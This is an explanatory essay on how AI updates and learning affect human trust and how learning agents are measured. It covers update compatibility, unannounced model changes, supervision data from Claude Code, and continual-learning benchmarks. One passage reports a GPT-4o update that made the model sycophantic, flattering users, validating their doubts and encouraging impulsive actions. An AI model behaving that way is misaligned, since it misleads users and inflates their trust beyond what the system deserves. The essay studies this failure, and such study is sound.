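Version A makes half as many errors as the old version but takes up five times as much of her time. It gets one invoice in ten wrong whether the supplier is foreign or domestic, so her rule no longer helps her choose which invoices to check. Checking every invoice would take 500 minutes, and so would dealing with the errors if she checked none. She can only do better by finding a new pattern in its mistakes. Version B takes no extra time at first, and will save her time once she learns which foreign invoices it can now handle.

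A clerk who had never noticed the old version's weakness and accepted everything would lose 1,000 minutes to its errors, and half that with either replacement. An update that changes where an agent makes errors therefore does the most harm to the users whose trust was best calibrated.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with what users have learned. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right:

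compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Version A scores 72/80, or 0.90, and version B scores 1.0. Version A's score is close to the minimum of 0.875, because a version that is right on 90 of the 100 invoices must be right on at least 70 of the 80 that the old version got right. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the expected score would be exactly 0.90, so version A is about as compatible as a replacement built by someone who had never seen the old version.

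The score also counts every regression equally. Eight regressions would do little damage if they were on invoices that the clerk's manager makes her check anyway, but could be a disaster if they were on large unchecked payments.

### The experiment by Bansal and colleagues

Bansal and colleagues tested how updates affect people who have learned where an AI fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a workshop version of their work, describes an experiment in which people decided over 150 rounds whether to follow an AI's advice. An update at round 75 raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. The update was compatible with the pattern of errors that some participants had learned, but for others it introduced errors in cases the old version had handled correctly. The researchers compared performance under both kinds of update with performance when there was no update.

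The compatible update improved the joint performance of the person and the AI, while the incompatible one made it worse, even though both improved the AI by the same amount. People learned the original pattern of errors and performance settled, then the update disrupted it before it settled again. The harm thus came largely from having to relearn, and would matter most if updates arrived faster than users could adjust. The experiment depended on a pattern of errors that people could learn in 75 rounds, and users who see an AI's mistakes as random have no such knowledge to lose.

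An update is compatible if it stays correct on the cases the old version got right, and developers can't assume this will happen without effort. Bansal and colleagues retrained classifiers for three high-stakes tasks and found that more training data made them more accurate, but compatibility was sometimes surprisingly low. Ordinary training reduces the total number of errors regardless of which cases they fall on, so it doesn't specifically preserve the old version's correct answers.

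### Training against regressions

Bansal and colleagues proposed adding a penalty for new errors to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. In simplified form:

total loss = loss on all cases + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

The developer chooses λ. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training, and as λ rises, training gives more weight to keeping what the old version could do.

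Suppose the vendor also has a version C, which gets 93 of the 100 invoices right but only 76 of the 80 that the old system got right. Four of its seven errors are therefore regressions. If each error adds 1 to the loss and each regression adds a further λ, the total loss is 10 + 8λ for version A, 10 for version B and 7 + 4λ for version C. Ordinary training, which has no penalty for regressions, would favour C because it makes the fewest errors. Once λ exceeds 0.75, B has the lowest loss because it has no regressions, even though it makes three more errors than C.

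The clerk who checks only foreign invoices would lose 300 minutes with version C and 100 with version B, so for her sake the vendor should give up the extra accuracy. The clerk who accepts everything would lose 350 minutes with C and 500 with B. A new customer, who has no habits to disrupt, would also do better with C in the long run. No single value of λ suits all of them. If the vendor sets λ very high, training will produce a near copy of the old version, because an exact copy would be perfectly compatible.

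*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore adapts the penalty to each user. In one test, six groups of people, such as husbands, wives and unmarried people, stood in for users. Choosing the method separately for each group improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by 4% to 61%, but some methods made it worse for particular groups, by up to 22%. With personalised versions, two clerks at the same firm also could no longer learn from each other's experience of the agent.

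### Judging whether an update has helped

The clerk may be able to choose between the old version and the new one. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied how well people make this choice when their own feedback has prompted the update. They analysed data from 280 people who watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid. The agent gained points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and each step.

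In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The program then looked through a small set of agents, which the researchers had trained in advance by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), and picked the one that agreed most with the corrections so far. The agent therefore didn't learn from participants during the experiment, but switched to a different ready-made policy, meaning a rule for choosing moves. Three groups watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep:

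- One group saw both policies on the board where they had just given feedback.
- Another saw them on a board picked at random.
- A third saw them on the board where their scores differed most, which Solomon and colleagues call a salient contrast.

A control group read only that the agent had been updated, and had to accept the new version. The updates improved performance on the feedback board in 74% of cases, but improved average performance over 18 different boards in only 65%, so a person who accepted every update would have been right about two thirds of the time.

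The best demonstration depended on what people had to judge. People who saw the feedback board recognised 89.8% of the updates that helped on that board, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the salient contrast. But when an update lowered average performance over the 18 boards, they correctly rejected it only 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for people who saw the salient contrast.

Solomon and colleagues think people often assume their feedback has helped. That may partly explain why people accepted a harmful update after seeing the feedback board, but many of them may also have judged what they saw correctly. The program had chosen the new policy because it matched their corrections, so the policy was likely to look good on that board even if it did worse elsewhere. Similarly, a clerk who tests an updated agent only on the invoices she has just corrected could miss that it does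 worse on others.

The statistics probably overstate the evidence somewhat. The main comparison between these two groups, of 62 and 73 people, gave a Mann–Whitney U of 24,771. With one score per person, U can't exceed 62 × 73, or 4,526, so the test must have counted each person's choices separately, as Holland and Neyedli's test probably did. Still, this alone is unlikely to explain the gap of 31 percentage points in rejecting harmful updates.

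People who saw the salient contrast also ended with better agents, which averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for random boards and 8.11 for the control group. The comparison with the control group is unfair, because its members couldn't reject a bad update. Satisfaction was a poor guide to which demonstration worked. People rated all three about equally overall, and thought the feedback board best showed how their corrections had changed the agent.

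To find the most revealing board, the program had to know how many points each outcome was worth. An invoice vendor rarely knows the right budgets in advance, but it can list the invoices on which two versions disagree and let the clerk judge them. Version A and the old version disagree on at least 26 of the 100 invoices, including all eight regressions. A random sample of 26 would contain only about two of the regressions. The clerk would still have to count the improvements as well as the regressions, because a few striking failures could put her off a version that is better overall.

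### What a notice of an update can do

When the clerk is notified of an update, she knows that her record of the old version is no longer direct evidence about the agent she is using. Suppose she has seen it get 200 domestic invoices right in a row, and an update then lowers its accuracy on them to 80%. She learns that it got eight of the next 40 wrong. If she follows the Beta model, with both counts starting at 1, and doesn't know about the update, her trust will still be 0.96, and she'll go on accepting its proposals. If she had been notified and had restarted the counts before those 40 invoices, her trust would be 0.79, and she would check. But restarting would also discard evidence that still applies, since most updates leave most answers unchanged.

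There is less evidence on how people respond to notices. Solomon and colleagues cite Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), who found that just telling users a model had been updated can help repair trust after failures. This is welcome only if the update fixed the failures. They also cite Wang and Yin (2023), who found that an update that changes a model's explanations can change how accurate and consistent people think the model is. A clerk might therefore mistake a new style of explanation for a change in skill.

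Solomon's participants were told before each comparison that updates could make the agent worse, which is a more specific warning than most notices contain. Those who saw the feedback board still accepted 58% of the harmful updates. A warning about updates in general evidently can't replace evidence about the particular update.

Even an accurate notice may not change what people do. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, to shorten long delays. A message inside the product explained the change. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then added notices at startup and made the setting easier to see, but most users kept the lower default. Some may have preferred faster answers, and others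 may not have connected the poorer answers with a setting they could change.

### Changes that users noticed before developers explained them

Many changes to language models reach users without useful notice. In an early study, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart and found that accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%. Those versions are now more than three years old, but developers have since described similar surprises and explained some of their causes.

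On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. Such a change can raise trust while making the system less trustworthy, because a user who judges the system by comparing its answers with her own opinions will find that they agree more often.

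A model's name is also a poor guide to whether the model has changed. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted in a blog post on the incident, citing OpenAI's account, that the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch.

A system can get worse even when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a period of poor answers to three faults in the equipment and software that ran Claude. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but after a routine change to how Anthropic spread the load across servers, it affected 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word.

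The misrouted requests help explain why users disagreed about whether Claude had got worse. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and their follow-up messages were then likely to go there too. One user could therefore see many poor answers while a colleague saw none, and both could have well-calibrated trust in the service they were getting.

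Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The first complaints were also hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. If an agent is right 90% of the time and never changes, about 7% of users will still see three or more errors in their next ten tasks, so among millions of users, some will always have reason to think the agent has got worse.

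Similar complaints in spring 2026 led Anthropic to three changes in Claude Code and related products. None of them altered the underlying models.

| Introduced | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Less reasoning by default | Seemed less intelligent to users | 7 April |
| 26 March | A bug kept deleting earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | 10 April |
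| 16 April | An instruction to keep answers short | Lower coding quality | 20 April |

The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A single user could hardly have measured a drop that small. If success fell from 80% to 77%, she would need about 2,900 tasks with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Users may have noticed larger losses on particular kinds of task, or the effects of the other two changes.

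Anthropic has since promised to test more broadly, release changes more gradually and have more of its own staff use the public version. It says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the faults. A vendor can test a clerk's report that "the agent put this courier bill under travel, and last week it didn't", but not a general complaint that the agent has got worse.

### Why growing reliance need not mean growing trust

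Data from deployed systems can cover far more people than most experiments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code. At the time, the agent asked permission before each action by default, but users could turn on what Anthropic calls auto-approval and let it act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

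Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users watch more closely, because someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt, and experienced users may give the agent harder tasks.

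Anthropic says the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests a "steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that some of it may only reflect people learning how to change a setting. The average could also rise without anyone changing their habits, if people who dislike the agent stop using it. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users auto-approve 60% of their sessions and the other 80 auto-approve 10%, for an average of 20%. If 18 of the first 20 and 12 of the other 80 go on to reach 750 sessions, the average among those who remain is 40%, even if none of them auto-approves more than before.

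Better models could produce the same rise. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and those who reached 750 sessions were often using a newer model by then than in their first 50. Anthropic (2026) gave outside researchers access to summaries of its usage data, including METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer Claude models save users considerably more time than older ones. Users who let a better agent do more may be matching their reliance to its competence.

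Anthropic points out, however, that the longest turns grew gradually, without jumps when it released new models. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This is some evidence that models alone don't explain the change, but users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, and Anthropic was also improving the rest of the product daily. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled, so the mix of users may matter a good deal.

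People also began to use the agent for different work. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. A person may watch an agent closely while it repairs a payment system but let it draft a report alone, so less supervision in April than in October doesn't necessarily mean more trust. Each instruction from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts may have trusted the agent more, or they may have given it clearer instructions.

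Researchers could better separate these explanations by following the same people across an update, especially if Anthropic gave a randomly chosen half of them the new version a few weeks after the rest. If auto-approval rose equally in both halves during those weeks, the new model would not be the cause. The researchers would also have to count the people who left and compare similar tasks. Even then, they would need to ask people how competent they thought the agent was, because someone can stop checking its work out of boredom.

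Approval rates may be a poor measure of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission but rejected 39% of its plans. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so approving nearly all of them could have been good judgement, but Anthropic suspects that many people were clicking without reading. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans replaced most requests with an automatic check unless users or administrators had chosen another default. Any later rise in unattended work will therefore include sessions whose users never decided to trust the agent to work unattended.

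## Measuring how well an agent learns

Counts of approvals and interruptions show how people treat an agent. Measuring what the agent can do requires giving it tasks and marking its answers, repeatedly if it is learning. Suppose the clerk's firm tries two invoice agents and tests each on 100 fresh invoices after every 50 corrections.

| Corrections so far | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
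| 50 | 62% | 79% |
| 100 | 72% | 80% |
| 150 | 80% | 80% |

Both agents get 80% of invoices right today, but A has been improving steadily and B seems to have stopped. A firm that tested them only today would see no difference. B made fewer mistakes during the trial. A looks like the better choice for next year, though it too could level off. With only 100 invoices per test, A's latest rise of eight points could easily be luck, but its rise from 50% to 80% almost certainly isn't.

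Which agent learns faster depends on what "faster" means. Agent A gained 12 points from its first 50 corrections and agent B gained 9, but B needed far fewer corrections to reach 75%. A tester therefore has to define "faster" before comparing them.

Learning one task can also affect performance on another. Researchers in continual learning, the study of systems that learn tasks one after another, measure these effects.

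| Quantity | What a tester records |
|---|---|
| Starting performance | Success rate before the agent has practised the task |
| Speed of learning | Practice needed to reach a stated success rate |
| Final level | Success rate once further practice stops helping |
| Backward transfer | Change on earlier tasks after the agent learns later ones |
| Forgetting | Backward transfer when the change is a loss |
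| Forward transfer | Change on a new task because of what the agent learned earlier |
| Recovery | Practice needed to regain the old success rate after the task changes |

### The accuracy table

In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed testing a system on every task each time it finishes learning one. Suppose an invoice agent learns courier bills, then software licences, then repair invoices. Each row of the table shows its accuracy on all three after it finishes learning one of them.

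| Tested | Courier bills | Software licences | Repair invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| After learning courier bills | 90 | 30 | 25 |
| After learning licences | 70 | 88 | 35 |
| After learning repairs | 60 | 75 | 85 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato calculate three figures from such a table. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

average accuracy = (60 + 75 + 85) / 3 = 73.3

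Backward transfer compares the agent's final accuracy on each task with its accuracy just after learning that task. It leaves out the last task, because nothing came after it:

backward transfer = [(60 − 90) + (75 − 88)] / 2 = −21.5

Forward transfer compares accuracy on each task just before the agent starts learning it with the accuracy of an untrained agent. It leaves out the first task:

forward transfer = [(30 − 20) + (35 − 20)] / 2 = 12.5

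The agent has lost an average of 21.5 points on the first two kinds of invoice, and its earlier learning gave it a head start of 12.5 points on the last two. The head start doesn't measure how quickly the agent learns, so an agent could have no forward transfer by this measure and still learn repair invoices from half the usual number of examples. To measure speed, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often than once per task, so that each column of the table becomes a learning curve.

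### What the averages hide

The average of 73.3 gives each kind of invoice equal weight. If 80% of the clerk's invoices are courier bills and the rest are split evenly among the other kinds, the agent will get only 64% of her invoices right.

Backward transfer can also look good when an agent has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. The networks saw each task's 1,000 examples either once or five times before moving to the next task. The table shows final average accuracy, with backward transfer in brackets.

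| Method | One pass | Five passes |
|---|---|---|
| One network, tasks in sequence | 53% (−8) | 43% (−40) |
| A separate small network for each task | 56% (0) | 67% (0) |
| Gradient episodic memory | 86% (+5) | 89% (−2) |
| One network, all tasks mixed together | 83% | 89% |

The separate networks forgot nothing, because learning a new task didn't change the old networks. Each new network started as a copy of the last, so it could build on earlier learning. But each had only a twentieth as many internal units as the single network, and together they were right only 56% of the time after one pass. A buyer who compared only backward transfer would reasonably prefer them to the single network trained for five passes, but might not ask why they had learned so little.

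The single network had the opposite problem. With more practice, its final accuracy fell from 53% to 43%, although the two published figures for each condition imply that its average accuracy just after learning a task rose from about 61% to 81%. It learned the tasks better but then forgot much more of them. When an agent forgets, its scores on tests given right after training can therefore rise while it becomes less useful.

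A learning agent's score also depends heavily on the order in which it meets its tasks, which the three averages don't show. The same kind of network reached 83% after one pass when the examples from all 20 tasks were mixed together, but 53% when the tasks came one at a time. The clerk's agent may therefore do well in a trial that mixes all kinds of invoice and badly in a month when nearly all the invoices come from couriers.

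The averages also leave out how much time and practice the learning took. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, gradient episodic memory, stores some examples from each past task. Before each training step, it checks whether the step would increase the network's errors on the stored examples, and if so, it changes the step just enough to prevent that. Training on the rotated digits took 135 seconds with this method and 11 seconds with the plain network. These times are trivial for digits, but a firm that pays for computing, or for a clerk's time to correct mistakes, needs to know how much practice a score required.

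### Metrics for lifelong learning

*Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a larger group of measures for a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme's systems drove simulated cars, flew simulated drones and played strategy games, so the measures had to work for any task with a score. Testers alternate between learning blocks, in which the agent practises, and evaluation blocks, in which they test it with learning switched off.

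Their measure of forgetting, performance maintenance, uses every later test of a task, whereas Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's backward transfer uses only the last one. For the invoice agent, the changes are −20 and −30 for courier bills and −13 for licences, which average −21. That is close to the backward transfer of −21.5, but the two measures can differ more. If accuracy on courier bills had fallen from 90 to 50 after the agent learned licences and returned to 90 after it learned repairs, backward transfer would show no loss on courier bills, while performance maintenance would show an average loss of 20 points. Performance maintenance describes the clerk's experience better, because she would have had to deal with the errors in the meantime.

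For transfer between two tasks, New and colleagues divide the change by the sum of the two scores:

transfer = (score after − score before) / (score after + score before)

Learning licences therefore has a backward transfer of (70 − 90) / (70 + 90), or −0.125, to courier bills. This formula still works when the earlier score is zero, unlike a simple ratio. But a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 45% to 90%, and New and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on initial performance.

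Two further measures compare the agent with a specialist, a copy that practises only one task. Relative performance is the agent's total score during practice on a task divided by the specialist's total over the same amount of practice. Sample efficiency combines how high each one gets with how long it takes:

sample efficiency = (agent's final level / specialist's final level) × (specialist's practice / agent's practice)

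Suppose a specialist reaches 90% after 200 invoices. An agent that reaches 90% after 100 invoices has a sample efficiency of 2, and so does an agent that levels off at 45% after 50, though the clerk could use only the first. Relative performance is similarly ambiguous. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022) notes that a value above one can mean faster learning, a higher final level or both. It is safer to report the level and the amount of practice separately.

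New and colleagues intended people to read the measures together, and *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of why. One team in the programme compared two ways of learning to recognise household objects in a simulator. The faster learner had a sample efficiency of 3.40 and a performance maintenance of −20.81; the slower one had 1.61 and −0.44. The team continued with the slower learner because it was more stable, but someone who needed a robot for a single short job could reasonably have chosen the faster one.

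Baker and colleagues also report how the arrangement of practice affected a system that learned to drive simulated cars and motorcycles. Relative performance averaged 2.49 when the system practiced each task in one long block, and 1.85 when it did the same amount of practice in shorter blocks with other tasks in between (p = 0.038). Relative performance was the only one of the five measures to differ at the usual 5% level, so the evidence is modest.

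The team suspected that the system was protecting skills it had only half learned. Part of the system resisted changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, and when blocks were short, it began doing so before the system had learned those tasks well. When the team cut this resistance to a tenth, relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07, as they had predicted, so protecting old knowledge can evidently also hinder improving it. Performance maintenance also seemed to improve, though the change narrowly missed statistical significance. But sample efficiency fell by about half, from 7.07 to 3.23.

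Results varied a lot between runs of the same system, so New and colleagues recommend copying an agent after its initial training, running each copy through the same series of tasks and reporting results across the copies. One firm's experience with a learning agent is only one such run.

### When nobody marks where one task ends

To fill in the accuracy table, a tester must know when one task ends and the next begins. In a firm, that boundary is rarely clear. A supplier may change its invoice layout without telling anyone, and invoices in the old and new layouts may both arrive for weeks.

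New and colleagues allow for tests without evaluation blocks, in which the agent keeps learning while its conditions change. In one of their examples, a car practises the same route at noon in fog, then at dusk in rain, then in sunshine at varying times of day. Testers record the droop, which is how far performance falls after a change, and the recovery time, which is how much practice the agent needs to return to its earlier level. If an invoice agent falls from 90% to 60% after the layout changes and needs 40 invoices to get back to 90%, its droop is 30 points and its recovery time is 40 invoices.

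The tester needs to know when the change happened, even though the agent doesn't. Recovery is also hard to measure when each result is only right or wrong. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has about a one in ten chance of getting its next ten invoices all right, which could look like a full recovery to 90%. Another agent may never return to its old level, so it would have no recovery time to average. Baker and colleagues report that they tried and failed to create a measure of recovery, and their five main measures don't include one.

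*Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020) does without task boundaries by dividing experience into periods of equal length, which may start or end in the middle of a task. Backward transfer is then the change in performance on earlier tasks over one or more periods. The clerk could do something similar by keeping a fixed set of old invoices of every kind and testing the agent on them each Friday.

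Testing on fixed dates can still understate a sudden change if the evaluator relies on the agent's ordinary work. Suppose the agent gets 90% of its 40 weekly invoices right, then a layout changes halfway through a week and it gets only half of the next 20 right before recovering over the weekend. Its weekly results will be 90%, 70% and 90%, a drop of 20 points, although its accuracy actually fell by 40. Shorter periods would show the fall more clearly, but each would contain fewer invoices, so the results would be noisier.

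If the agent learns from every correction, it may learn the answers to the Friday test, and its score would then rise even if it had learned nothing else. The vendor could prevent this by testing a copy with learning switched off, as in New and colleagues' evaluation blocks, and discarding the copy afterwards.

### Language-model agents that learn from experience

Many agents built on language models learn through stored memory, while the model's parameters stay the same. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) evaluates such agents by average performance, forward transfer and backward transfer, with an agent that has no prior experience as the baseline for forward transfer.

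A memory test alone does not show whether an agent has learned. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes testing whether an agent retrieves the right memory from testing whether it has learned. An invoice agent might recall that the clerk moved a courier bill from travel to postage and still put the next courier bill under travel.

Researchers have built many tests of learning itself in the past two years. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several, including LifelongAgentBench, which uses tasks that depend on one another; SWE-Bench-CL, which arranges software problems from the same project in sequence; and FutureSim, in which agents forecast world events as news arrives. The paper adds a test in which agents run a series of machine-learning experiments, and measures how earlier work affects where they start, what they try and how well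 they finish. *AhaBench* (2026) and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) are newer tests.

In all these tests, a capable model may do well without learning anything. If an agent gets 80% of invoices right in its first month, that may reflect the model's prior knowledge of accounting. A score may also rise because the later tasks are easier. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) deals with both problems by running the same agent on the same tasks with its memory on and then off, and defines the gain as the difference between the two scores.

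Suppose the clerk's vendor did this for two months, and the second month's invoices were harder.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 80% | 78% |
| Without memory | 65% | 55% |
| Gain | 15 points | 23 points |

The agent's success rate fell, but its memory was helping more. The control can also show whether an improvement came from learning or from a vendor's update. If a new model raised both rows by ten points, the success rate would rise but the gain would stay the same.

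Asawa and colleagues then divide the gain by the most it could have been:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

In the second month, the invoice agent's normalised gain is 23 / 45, or 51%, which means it has made about half of the improvement available to it.

### What the agents learned in Continual Learning Bench

The benchmark has six kinds of task: working in an unfamiliar codebase, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting sales. Asawa and colleagues gave each one a hidden structure that an agent could discover only by working on it, and had two or three specialists check that the task was realistic and learnable.

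In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, a simulated migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

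Asawa and colleagues compared several ways of keeping experience. The simplest was to leave the full history of earlier work in the model's context, the text it reads before answering. A notepad agent wrote its own notes instead. Mem0 automatically extracted memories and retrieved the most relevant ones, and ACE updated a playbook after each problem. The table shows results for two models. Reward is the final score relative to GPT-5.4 without memory, on a scale where 100% is the maximum, and cost is the average for one run of a task.

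| Model and method | Normalised gain | Normalised reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% | 22.3% | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 23.9% | 19.0% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% | 3.5% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2% | 15.1% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE | 8.6% | 4.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% | 8.0% | $14.30 |

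The best agent captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than systems designed to manage memory. The results for ACE and the notepad support this, but Mem0 gained as much as the full history with the same model at the same cost. Those two gains had wide margins of error, of 5.9 and 9.1 percentage points.

The notepad agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows why gain and reward both matter. It benefited considerably from its notes, but it started so low that it ended barely above GPT-5.4 with no memory. A vendor could truthfully advertise how much such an agent learns, even though a rival that learned nothing did almost as well.

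The averages also combine very different tasks. The best agent learned clearly in sales forecasting and radio monitoring but hardly at all in poker, the codebase or the disease studies. In radio monitoring, the agent only had to keep a list of transmitters that had gone quiet, whereas in the disease studies it had to discount misleading correlations. On the database, much of the gain came from the agent with memory avoiding the zeros that the agent without memory often scored. Avoiding these failures is useful, but it does not mean that the agent kept getting better.

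Asawa and colleagues split the gain further into stability and plasticity to see how agents handled changing conditions. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, before the agent has had any feedback on the new conditions. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from adapting to each new set of conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad was the most stable but adapted less well. After the database migration, agents often kept outdated beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

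These results cover models released by spring 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and runs of at most 90 problems. An agent that works for a firm for a year could have memory problems that such short runs would not reveal. Asawa and colleagues also did not test any method that changes a model's parameters.

### When a lesson from one task harms another

An agent can forget without deleting anything. It may apply a new note to tasks the note does not fit, and do worse on work it used to get right. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an agent that repaired computer code over 12 rounds, in which the same families of task kept returning. The agent proposed skills as written instructions, and kept a skill only if it passed tests that ran the code.

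Cheng and colleagues compared a single memory for all tasks with one that supplied each skill only to the family of tasks it came from. Separating the memory raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. They held everything else fixed, including which skills the agent had kept, so the improvement came from where the agent applied those skills.

In 27 pairs of trials with the tasks in random order, the agent with separate memories scored 0.063 higher than the agent with a single memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory. The agent with a single memory therefore scored slightly lower, on average, than the agent that learned nothing. Without that third agent for comparison, a reader could have mistaken the 0.063 difference for the benefit of learning.

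The agent with separate memories kept 63 skills, and Cheng and colleagues observed no harmful ones. That is encouraging, but if each accepted skill had a 4% chance of being harmful, the agent would still have about a one in thirteen chance of accepting 63 without a harmful one. The method also needs a way to tell which family a task belongs to. An invoice agent could use the supplier's name, but it would then have to learn the same rule separately for each supplier that shares it.

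### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

Agents can also learn within a single task. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then reach the goal. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who completed it. An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with that baseline, so an agent that finishes only after long trial and error scores lower.

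In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and controls what information it keeps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses on games outside the public set. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for it.

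| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Its best result with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best with the standard harness. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so much of its apparent skill at learning depended on what the harness let the model keep.

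OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with it.

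Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol and one the adapter cannot explain.

Which harness to use depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A researcher comparing two models needs the standard harness, while a firm choosing a finished product needs a test of that product, including any memory it comes with.

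With the adapter, scores are too close to 100% to separate good learners from better ones, but the number of actions still can. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. So it needed less experience of these games than a typical successful player did. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize acknowledges, and a clerk's work often has neither. The scores also measure learning within a single game, so they don't show whether an agent would remember a game after learning ten others.

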